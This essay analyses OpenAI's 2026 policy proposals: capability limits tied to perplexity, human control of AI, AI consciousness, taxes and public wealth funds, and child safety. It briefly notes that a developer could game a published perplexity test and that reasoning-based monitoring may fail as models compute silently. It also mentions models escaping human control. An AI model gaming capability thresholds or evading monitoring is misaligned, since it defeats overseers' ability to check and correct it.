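In the November 1 Axios column, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI would talk "more and more" about speed limits, his name for mandatory safeguards on frontier models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had earlier suggested a more literal speed limit, in which developers might agree to cap the annual growth of frontier capabilities, with an international agency to inspect them.

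OpenAI has published two versions of the idea since the Axios column. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He didn't specify an initial limit or a date. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

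Both texts suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability, *p*, to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Researchers average −ln *p* over all the tokens to get the cross-entropy loss, *L*, and the perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

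Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's loss figures, measured on a fixed sample of the company's internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they would be. He isn't proposing that range as the limit.

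Perplexity is a single number that falls fairly steadily as models improve, but it would be hard to use in a law. Exame points out that companies use different data, and that training after the initial text-prediction stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. If the regulator published the test text, a company could also stay under the limit by making its model predict that text badly while improving it at everything else. This is why OpenAI wants to use perplexity only alongside other evaluations.

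OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor a model. Developers currently do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman has said this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A limit tied to monitoring would at least stop developers from building much stronger models while their main way of checking models was failing.

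Under these proposals, a developer that met the safety requirement could advance to the next threshold as fast as it liked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something closer to a speed limit, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The SAFE draft would give CAISI the legal power to impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into frontier models.

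OpenAI's November proposals also leave open who would enforce the limits. Lehane had promised mandatory safeguards, but Pachocki and Altman mostly describe standards that developers would share. OpenAI's experience suggests that shared standards won't be enough. The company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. Any developer in a voluntary agreement would face the same disadvantage, and if even one broke the agreement, the others could regret keeping to it.

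Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar think even a mandatory limit would be too weak. They want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Trump, by contrast, has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". A candidate who endorses speed limits will have to defend them against both positions, but the policy is too vague to defend because OpenAI hasn't yet said what the limit would be, when it would take effect or who would enforce it.

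### What it means for people to be in control

Human control can mean at least three things: that a person must approve each important decision, that someone can stop an AI system, or that people can choose, through politics and their own lives, what kind of society AI helps create. Lehane wants all three. He asks for human judgment in important decisions and a power to shut systems down, and he hopes people will "regain control over their own futures".

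A policy can secure one of these without the others. Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the government shut down any frontier model, and a state agency then uses one to decide claims for disability benefits. The government can stop the model, but no official looks at a claim before the model rejects it, and voters have had no say in whether a machine should do this work. If the agency has also dismissed its caseworkers, a shutdown would leave thousands of people without payments, so the government would hesitate to order one.

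Requiring an official to approve each rejection would help only if the official had the time and information to disagree. Someone who has to approve 300 rejections a day will mostly sign the model's decisions. TechCrunch asks more broadly what human control looks like when people increasingly have to use AI at school, at work, in healthcare and in dealing with the government. A right to have a person decide one's case might give people more of this kind of control than a kill switch would.

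It also matters which people are in control. In September, Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI and that powerful AI could put too much power in too few hands, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A single company with a reliable off switch would avoid the first danger but could still cause the second. Lehane's measures would mainly help people stop dangerous systems. They would do less to give ordinary people a say in how employers and governments use safe ones. That depends more on his answers about taxes, work and schools.

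### "AI is a machine, not a person"

Lehane supports his answer with a claim about the nature of AI. "AI is a machine, not a person," Lehane writes, adding that it has no soul or feelings. He expects growing debate about AI consciousness and personhood, and he says the core issue is whether people need to stay in charge or could become "ancillary to the technology". His reasoning seems to be:

1. AI is a machine without feelings, so it is not a person.
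2. Only persons should have authority over people's lives.
3. Therefore, people must stay in charge of AI.

Lehane doesn't state the second step, but the argument needs something like it. The conclusion doesn't depend on the first statement, though many people would accept all three. Generals are persons, and elected civilians still command them, because voters can remove the civilians. Similarly, no one would have elected a conscious AI system, and it could have goals that conflict with ours or make mistakes that nobody could detect. Those are good reasons for people to stay in charge whether or not it has feelings.

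AI isn't easy to control just because it is a machine. Lehane (2026) notes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a model can violate human intent without being conscious or malicious. A candidate can therefore argue for keeping people in control on grounds of safety and democratic accountability, without taking a position on the nature of AI minds.

The claim that AI has no feelings matters more for how people may treat AI systems. If a model could suffer, its developer might have obligations to it while keeping full authority over it, much as farmers have authority over animals but shouldn't be cruel to them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim, because obligations to its models could restrict how it trains and sells them. Legal personhood is a separate matter, since corporations have it without having feelings.

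The main opposing view on AI consciousness draws on functionalism, the theory that a mind is conscious because of how it processes information and not because of what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a machine that processed information in the right way would be conscious, so calling AI a machine wouldn't show that it has no feelings. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) took a form of functionalism as a working assumption and assessed AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. It concluded that no system at the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with those features. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future and that companies should prepare for it.

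Critics of functionalism reply that consciousness may depend on biology, so a computer could behave exactly like a conscious being and feel nothing. Researchers have no agreed test to decide between these views. A model's reports of feelings are weak evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Lehane may well be right about today's models, but he is more certain than the evidence justifies, especially about the more capable models a president elected in 2028 would face.

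Lehane says the public has already made up its mind, citing a poll in which 81% of voters said AI couldn't have a soul and 15% said it could. But having a soul isn't the same as being conscious. An atheist may think that nobody has a soul but that a machine could feel pain. The poll also measures what voters believe, not whether they are right, and it didn't cover who should be in charge. The AP-NORC finding that about 8 in 10 adults rate human control of AI as highly important supports Lehane's conclusion much more directly.

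### OpenAI's record on regulation

TechCrunch reports that Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute called Lehane's safety positions disingenuous because OpenAI had opposed legislation with similar measures. Her best example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. It would have covered systems costing over $100 million to train and let the state's attorney general sue developers when someone used their technology to cause harm, according to Rachael Myrow's report for NPR, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

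People could oppose SB 1047 and still support other safety rules. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that the bill tried to regulate a general-purpose technology in a way that left developers unsure what they had to do. The Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi called it well intentioned but ill informed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that legislators responded to the controversy with bills that focused on transparency and left out provisions such as developer liability. California's SB 53, which OpenAI now supports, is therefore milder than SB 1047, which OpenAI fought. But in his essay, Lehane goes beyond SB 53 and asks for a shutdown power, which SB 1047 would have required.

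OpenAI has moved from favoring strict federal rules to resisting state ones, and then back toward strict rules. A few years before 2025, it advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025, it asked the federal government to limit state regulation, arguing that states could undermine American innovation. *Don't Trust Trump?* (Claypool, 2026) recounts that Altman told a Senate hearing it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules.

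OpenAI endorsed the California, New York and Illinois laws in its June 2026 agenda. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four more California bills, covering independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills and said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

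Lehane also said that AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and he thought voluntary commitments would no longer be enough if AI began to speed up its own development. He argued that frontier developers shouldn't write their own safety rules in private. His last reason, that people won't adopt a technology they don't trust, is easier to believe because it is commercial.

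Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's concern about capabilities is real. OpenAI says it gave up development time in September to work on safety and security, and its own models had caused one of the summer's most serious incidents. But its positions have also followed the political mood. It favored licensing when governments were alarmed about AI, asked for fewer state rules after Trump returned to office, and moved toward mandatory rules as Democrats looked likely to win the midterms. Transformer reports that in May some OpenAI employees raised concerns with Lehane's team about the company's links to a super PAC and some of its policy actions.

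Both explanations could be true, and either would lead OpenAI to behave the same way as long as AI keeps advancing and Democrats keep winning. Brennan's charge would look stronger if OpenAI publicly supported mandatory rules in general but worked to weaken each bill that contained them, and weaker if it endorsed a bill with binding standards that also left stronger state laws in place. Without waiting for Congress, OpenAI could publish a comprehensive plan for what it would do if a model escaped human control. TechCrunch notes that neither OpenAI nor other leading developers have published one.

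## Who should gain from AI's wealth, and what should taxes do?

DCNews paraphrases Lehane's second question as what tax law should look like in the age of AI. Key4biz describes the underlying issue as who will collect the new wealth if AI makes the economy far more productive.

Lehane cites polling in which 84% of voters think AI will benefit the richest 1% and 41% think people like themselves will gain financially over the next five years, according to Qazinform's *The AI debate is about to change*. At least a quarter of voters must expect both, so not all of the 84% expect to lose out. But 59% of voters either expect no gain for people like themselves or aren't sure. Lehane accepts that fast growth won't spread its benefits automatically.

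### How the money would reach workers

Lehane proposes tax incentives for workers who learn AI skills, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new approaches to employee ownership and profit-sharing. TechCrunch found little concrete detail in these ideas, so how much they would help workers would depend on choices Lehane leaves to the candidates.

Suppose a worker spends $2,000 on a course and the government offers a tax credit for half the cost. Someone who owes $3,000 in income tax saves $1,000. Someone who owes $200 saves only $200, unless Congress makes the credit refundable, so that the government pays out the rest. A deduction would favor high earners more, because deducting $2,000 saves someone in the 37% tax bracket $740 and someone in the 12% bracket $240. In each case the worker first has to find the money and time for the course, and most of the benefit depends on getting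 a better-paid job afterwards. Retired people and those who can't work would get nothing.

Easier access to capital could mean government loan guarantees or grants for new businesses. These would help workers who want to start a company, and perhaps the people they hire. But most workers don't want to run a business, and a borrower whose business fails may still have to repay the loan. Also, if AI lets one former bookkeeper open a cheap accounting service, it lets thousands of others do the same, and competition will hold down what each can earn.

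Profit-sharing is the most direct of the three, but it pays only people who still have jobs. If a company with 200 employees earns $10 million a year and shares a tenth of it equally, each employee gets $5,000. If the company then uses AI to halve its staff and its profit rises to $15 million, the remaining 100 employees get $15,000 each, while the 100 who left get nothing. Teachers and nurses at public institutions have no profits to share, and contractors usually don't qualify. Employee ownership has the same gaps, and workers who hold shares in their employer can also lose their jobs and savings together if it fails.

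As far as the reports show, none of this would require AI companies to pay anything. The Treasury would pay for the tax incentives, and employers would decide whether to share their profits. TechCrunch points out that Lehane's ideas differ from rules that would guarantee workers a share of AI's wealth or make companies pay the costs of replacing workers.

### OpenAI's proposals from January to November

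Lehane made bolder proposals in a January essay for midterm candidates. He imagined a new corporate structure in which the public would own roughly a third of a company, alongside its investors and employees. He also wanted a national goal of linking AI use to an income of $147,000, about what he thought a secure middle-class life required. Employees who become more productive by using AI would share in the value they create, and AI companies would face pressure to publish real-time data on productivity gains. Jones called the proposals unusually detailed and said they went further than many AI companies had been willing to go in public.

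Lehane didn't explain how the public would acquire its third. To show that the idea was realistic, he pointed to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which holds about 30% of the business and governs it. But the foundation's board decides how to spend its money. Citizens don't elect the board or receive dividends, so the foundation's stake is quite different from public ownership.

On April 6, OpenAI published a 13-page blueprint from its global affairs team, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which went further than Lehane had on taxes. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes its suggestion of "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", along with possible taxes on corporate income, AI-driven returns and automated labor. The taxes were meant to keep programs such as Social Security funded if less of the country's income came from wages.

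The blueprint also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that the blueprint left policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. Employers would provide the blueprint's "efficiency dividends" as higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. For example, employers and unions could try a 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if output held up. OpenAI called all these ideas "early and exploratory", and had received more than 400 responses by June.

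Specific figures began to appear over the summer. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered talks about giving the government 5% of the company. According to Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Altman also proposed seeding a public fund with a 2.5% tax, paid in shares, on companies above a certain market value.

How much each American would gain depends heavily on the size of the public stake. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors put money into OpenAI at that valuation in November. At that price, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund paid out 4% of that value a year, each person would get about $7. The one-third public stake that Lehane imagined in January would be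 worth about $1,200 a person and pay about $49 a year at the same rate. These sums would grow if OpenAI became more valuable or if other companies contributed, but a small stake in one company wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

| | January essay | April blueprint | November essay, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | About a third of a company; savings accounts for newborns | Public Wealth Fund | None |
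| Taxes | No specific increase | Possible increases on capital gains, corporate income, AI returns and automated labor | Incentives for learning AI skills |
| Workers' share of gains | Productive AI users share in the value they create | Better pay and benefits or shorter hours | Employee ownership and profit-sharing |
| Entrepreneurs | Looser occupational licensing | Shared tools, financing and infrastructure | Easier access to capital |

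Lehane therefore kept the idea of employees sharing in their company's gains and developed the proposal to help entrepreneurs. But TechCrunch, Key4biz and Jolyen list the same three economic proposals from November, none of which includes higher taxes on capital or a public stake in AI companies. He seems to have dropped the ideas that would cost OpenAI and its shareholders the most.

OpenAI may still support its April proposals, since the November essay was a personal one and didn't withdraw them. Lehane may also have wanted to avoid ideas that would put off one of the parties. That might explain why the essay left out tax increases, but it is a weaker explanation for omitting the wealth fund, because Trump and Republican senator Ted Cruz had both spoken favorably of one by then.

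### What a falling labor share means

Some economic data supports the fear that AI's gains will go to company owners. Gardels cites analysts at the Bank of America Institute who found that recent productivity gains were accumulating as corporate profits while labor income fell as a share of the economy. Economists can measure that share against gross domestic income, which is all the income generated by production in the country, including wages, profits, rent and interest.

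If gross domestic income is a round $30 trillion a year, a fall of one percentage point in employees' share would cost them $300 billion a year. Spread over about 160 million employees, that is nearly $1,900 each in yearly pay and benefits. A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $62.5 billion, would cover about a fifth of that loss for one year.

Employees' total pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Suppose total income grows by 5%, from $30 trillion to $31.5 trillion, while the labor share drops from 50% to 49%. Employees then receive about $15.4 trillion, up from $15 trillion but $315 billion less than if their share had held steady.

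AI can't be responsible for most of the long decline in the labor share, which was already several points below its early-1970s level when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists have attributed the earlier fall to globalization, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growing market power of large companies, though they disagree about how much each contributed.

AI may well have contributed to the more recent fall in the labor share, and it could have done so without replacing many workers. Building data centers raises profits at companies that sell chips and computing power. It also raises depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, because chips lose most of their value within a few years. Depreciation counts toward gross domestic income but doesn't go to employees, so it can lower the labor share. Tariffs and other taxes on production also count toward gross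 domestic income, so changes in them can move the share for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI replacing workers could explain the Bank of America Institute's finding, but so could companies raising prices faster than wages. A better test would be whether the labor share fell further in industries that adopted AI early than in similar ones that didn't.

A falling labor share threatens payroll tax revenue, whatever the cause. Employers and employees together pay 15.3% of most wages toward Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older people. If $300 billion moved from taxable wages to profits, those programs could lose up to $46 billion a year. The government would recover some revenue by taxing the profits, but that money wouldn't go to Social Security by default. A candidate who thinks AI will keep lowering the labor share needs another way to pay for pensions.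 A tax credit for AI courses would, if anything, reduce revenue further.

### Taxing profits, capital or AI itself

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that the present tax system penalizes companies for hiring people. An employer who pays someone $60,000 also owes $4,590 in payroll tax, but owes none if the $60,000 goes to AI software instead. Warren would begin with an excise tax on large data centers. She would also raise taxes on corporations and capital gains and strengthen the minimum tax on very profitable companies. Gardels reports that the money would go to healthcare, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance.

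Some investors agree with part of this. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who has invested in OpenAI, wants to end federal income tax on people earning less than $100,000 and tax capital more heavily, according to Fortune (2026). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute has also suggested revisiting the corporate tax rate.

Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28% would take another $7 from every $100 of profit. The increase would apply to any company that profits from AI, including a bank that uses it to cut staff. That is an advantage if most of the gains go to companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. Shareholders pay capital gains tax only when they sell, so a founder whose shares have risen by $1 billion owes nothing on the gain while holding them.

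The main worry is that such taxes would slow the growth they are meant to share. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, cites research from the libertarian Cato Institute that associates higher corporate tax rates with less research spending and fewer patents. He adds that higher capital gains taxes discourage investment in startups. The association doesn't prove causation, but the mechanism is plausible because investors put money into AI companies years before they expect a return. How much a tax would slow growth depends on the rate and on whether companies could deduct their research spending.

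A profits tax also raises nothing from a company that has no profits. An AI developer could be losing money while its customers use its products to lay people off. For this reason, Greg Casar wants to tax AI providers directly, at a higher rate for AI that big corporations use, according to an op-ed on Casar's congressional website. Revenue would rise with AI use. But providers could pass the tax on to customers, and it would be hard to tax AI that replaces a hospital's clerks without also taxing AI that helps its doctors find tumors.

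### Paying companies to keep people

The government could make employees cheaper, rather than making AI more expensive, by cutting the employer's payroll tax or giving companies a credit for each worker they retain. Brennan favors tax breaks for companies that hire people instead of automating their jobs. OpenAI's April blueprint also included wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train their staff, so the apparent absence of such incentives in November is more surprising. They would fit Lehane's emphasis on work and wouldn't cost OpenAI anything directly.

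These incentives can be expensive because companies collect them for jobs they would have kept anyway. For example, a company with 1,000 employees might plan to cut 50 jobs, but cut only 30 if it receives a credit of $2,000 per employee. The government would pay the credit for all 970 remaining workers, spending $1.94 million to save 20 jobs, or $97,000 per job. Congress could reduce the cost by limiting the credit to companies in industries where AI is spreading quickly, but officials would then have to decide which industries those are. A payroll tax cut would also leave Social Security with even less money, unless Congress replaced the lost revenue.

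### Giving the public a stake

Taxes take part of the income from AI after companies and investors have earned it. A public wealth fund would instead make citizens part-owners, so their income would rise with the companies' value. Gardels calls this "pre-distribution" and thinks it is needed because the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of stocks. Unless more people own stocks, most of the gains from a rising stock market will go to that group.

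The idea has supporters in both parties, but they want different kinds of fund. Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on their boards. Altman met Sanders to discuss the plan and agreed with its general aim, but thought 50% was too extreme. Anthropic has called for a national fund with stakes in AI. Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public ownership. Cruz supports a fund but opposes direct government ownership, and would rather give people accounts invested in index or mutual funds. Newsom also prefers that individuals and families own the shares.

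Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) offer a broader defense of government stakes in major companies. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, they argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes.

The most serious problem is the government's conflict of interest, which a critical blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, describes as perverse incentives. Suppose the government owned half of OpenAI, a stake worth $625 billion, and its safety regulator was considering blocking a new model. If blocking it reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the public fund would lose $62.5 billion. Sanders wants voting shares so that the government can stop companies from harming people, but the same shares would give it a financial reason to let them continue. Cruz's index funds would largely avoid this problem because each would hold only a little of any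 one AI company. But they would give the public a smaller part of the gains if AI companies grew much faster than the rest of the market.

Another objection, from Futurism, is that a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. The government's $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel, for example, rose to as much as $61 billion before dropping to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That was still far more than the government had invested, but a household relying on such a fund for rent would have felt the drop. Funds can reduce this problem by paying out a small, steady percentage of their average value over several years.

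Nicastro doubts that the government should manage more capital, given the $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans. The comparison is a little unfair, because those plans promised fixed pensions and failed to save enough for them. A fund that paid out only part of what it earned wouldn't build up that kind of debt. Political interference is a better reason for concern. Mint reports that the Trump administration has announced 43 deals involving stock or rights to acquire it, that analysts call the legal authority for many of them untested, and that nobody is in charge of the whole portfolio. A president who controlled a large AI fund could favor the companies in it, so Congress would need to give the fund's managers some independence.

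Antitrust policy would limit AI companies' profits before anyone taxed or shared them. The government could block mergers or exclusive deals that let a few companies dominate the market, and competition would then force them to charge less. Brennan supports limits on excessive market power, and Lehane's reported tax proposals don't include any. But lower prices help AI's customers first, including employers, some of whom would then find it more attractive to replace workers. Antitrust action could therefore stop AI developers from becoming too rich and powerful without doing much to raise the labor share, so it would work better alongside a tax than as a substitute for one.

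### The comparison with the New Deal

Lehane says the last peacetime presidential race during a comparable transformation was in 1932, and he credits Roosevelt's New Deal with giving ordinary Americans more economic power. He admits the analogy is imperfect and that the country isn't in a depression. A larger difference is that the New Deal imposed duties on the businesses that then held economic power.

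| What the laws of the 1930s required | Nearest reported proposal in Lehane's essay |
|---|---|
| Banks had to separate deposit-taking from most securities business and pay for deposit insurance (Banking Act, 1933) | No limit on AI companies' size or structure |
| Employers had to bargain with unions their workers chose (National Labor Relations Act, 1935) | New approaches to employee ownership |
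| Employers had to pay taxes toward pensions and unemployment insurance (Social Security Act, 1935) | No levy on AI companies |
| Employers had to pay a minimum wage and extra for overtime (Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938) | New approaches to profit-sharing |

These laws had serious gaps. For example, the three labor and social insurance laws originally left out most farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. But covered employers had to obey the laws, whereas Lehane's economic proposals would mostly help workers and entrepreneurs who chose to take part.

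The comparison fits Lehane's safety proposals better. In March 1933, Roosevelt temporarily closed the country's banks, and the government let them reopen only when it judged them sound. Lehane's call for independent evaluation and a power to shut down dangerous AI systems is fairly similar. He is more willing to accept New Deal methods for controlling rogue models than for limiting the concentration of wealth.

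Brennan told TechCrunch that the New Deal metaphor refers to using state power for the public's benefit, while Lehane's essay is a private company's attempt to promote policies that benefit itself. She considers the comparison ahistorical at best. She also objects that his whole program assumes mass adoption of AI will be good for society, an outcome nobody has yet seen.

The best reply to the first criticism is that Roosevelt was vague in 1932 too. He promised a "new deal" when he accepted the nomination but also campaigned on cutting federal spending, and most of the laws now associated with the phrase came later. Lehane was writing an essay to start a debate, and candidates can add the obligations he left out. Some people outside OpenAI also saw value in its earlier ideas. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* found a "solid foundation of redistributive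 ideas" in the April blueprint and advised lawmakers to hold the company to them.

This reply defends Lehane's right to use the comparison, but it doesn't strengthen his economic proposals. OpenAI had already thought of several stronger measures, so he didn't need candidates to invent them. Brennan's second point also stands. If AI's benefits turn out smaller than Lehane expects, there will be less profit to share, but workers who lost their jobs will need just as much help. A program funded by AI's success could then run short when people need it most.

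Some critics doubted OpenAI's commitment even when it proposed stronger measures. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said that changes as large as those in the April blueprint wouldn't happen without a major political effort, and called the document "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. He suggested that the AI industry redirect its political money and lobbying skills toward passing such an agenda. OpenAI could start by endorsing a bill that specifies a tax rate or the size of a public stake, and by saying how much it would pay.

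## How should children be protected and workers prepared?

Lehane's third question covers both children and jobs. A child who is ten at the 2028 election will start looking for full-time work between about 2036 and 2040, after years of school in which AI could do most of the homework. In his essay, Lehane pairs parents' fears about technology, which he thinks social media justified, with young workers' fear of losing "up to half the professional roles available to them".

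The two goals are also in tension, because protecting children mostly means limiting the AI they can use, while Lehane's plan for students and workers relies on giving them more of it.

### Age checks and parental controls

Lehane wants age-appropriate safeguards for children and parental control over how they use AI, according to Qazinform. He also wants specific rules for AI companions. Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale* describes these rules as restrictions on children's access. It's unclear from the reports whether he would ban companions for any age group.

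Rules like these work only if a company can tell who is a child. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but children can lie. Software can estimate age from a selfie, but the estimate is often wrong by a year or more, so it is least useful for separating 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. An identity document is more accurate, but some users have none and others reasonably don't want to send one. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to settle disputes about their age.

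OpenAI uses software to guess each user's age from their behavior so that it doesn't have to ask everyone for documents. Jones reports that ChatGPT adds guardrails to accounts that seem to belong to minors, and that adults flagged by mistake can send a photo to correct the error.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It flags 90 minors and 45 adults, and misses ten minors. OpenAI could catch more of those ten by flagging users on weaker evidence, but more adults would have to send photos. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in April, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*. At that scale, the rates in this example would leave more than nine million minors with the adult version.

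OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. The parent can't read the conversations but may receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

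These controls do nothing until a parent sets them up. A teenager can also unlink the account, though the parent gets a notice, or open another company's chatbot. The children who most need supervision may be the ones whose parents have the least time for it. OpenAI partly accepts this objection in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), which argues that responsibility shouldn't fall primarily on parents or young people, and that companies should build in safeguards by default. Default safeguards protect children whose parents have never opened the settings, so a candidate should probably care more about these safeguards than about parental controls.

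### Companions and loneliness

A survey by Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on media, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026). The figure includes both children who once asked for help with fractions and children who talk to a companion every night, so it doesn't show how many treat AI as a friend.

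The data on that question are better for older users. Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it for companionship. Among daily AI users, 50% had used it for companionship. In 14 of the countries, including the United States, the researchers used non-random online samples, so the percentages may not match the wider population.

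People who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than non-users, after researchers adjusted for other factors, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. A 70% increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. If 25 of every 100 non-users were very lonely, their odds would be 25 to 75, or about 0.33. Raising those odds by 70% gives 0.57, or about 36 of every 100 companion users.

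The researchers warn that they can't tell what causes the link. As with the link between using AI and trusting it, the effect could run either way. AI companions might make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends, or lonely people might seek out AI companions. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both, and the researchers can adjust only for factors they measured.

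Experiments could separate these explanations, but the best-known ones involved adults. In experiments that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues published in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person did. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with nearly 1,000 adults found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and let people choose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more.

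A candidate can support some rules before this research is done. Companies can keep sexual role-play away from minors, and make chatbots respond safely to a child who mentions suicide, with little downside for anyone else. A ban on companion chatbots for under-18s is harder to justify, because lonely teenagers who may get some relief from them would lose them too. The strongest case for a ban is that the long-term effects on children are unknown and companies profit from keeping children talking.

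Pplware reports that in the Gallup data, high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of in-person friendships rose, but stayed at about a third regardless of the quality of online-only friendships. This is again only a correlation, but school clubs seem at least as promising a response to loneliness as better chatbot filters.

### Child-safety laws

Federal law protects younger children better than teenagers. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, online services must get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The law applies to services aimed at children and to services whose operators know a user is under 13. It doesn't cover 13- to 17-year-olds.

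California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, deals specifically with companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. One weakness is that a company that never checks ages can more easily say it didn't know a user was a minor. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, avoids this problem by requiring regular reminders to users of all ages that the companion isn't human.

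In October 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the GUARD Act, which would go much further. It would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and bar them from offering AI companions to minors. This would close the loophole for companies that don't check ages, but adults would have to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot.

OpenAI has added several voluntary measures. Its *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposes ways to combat child sexual exploitation involving AI, and draws on advice from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In June, OpenAI called for an international institute on youth AI safety. In November, it announced in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that it had signed a charter on safer AI for children and pledged $2 million for research, slightly less than it spent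 on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

The research money is useful because scientists know little about companions' effects on children. But OpenAI can change its safeguards whenever it likes, and they don't bind smaller companies whose whole business is companions. Lehane's call for rules is worth more than OpenAI's pledges if the rules cover the whole industry and regulators can check whether the safeguards work. For example, a regulator could pose as 14-year-olds using test accounts and publish how each chatbot responded.

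### Keeping AI out of public schools

Lehane argues that banning AI in public schools would widen inequality because richer students would still learn to use it privately. Playtech objects that this argument assumes AI improves learning, which researchers haven't adequately shown. Trials suggest that AI's effect on learning depends mainly on how students use it.

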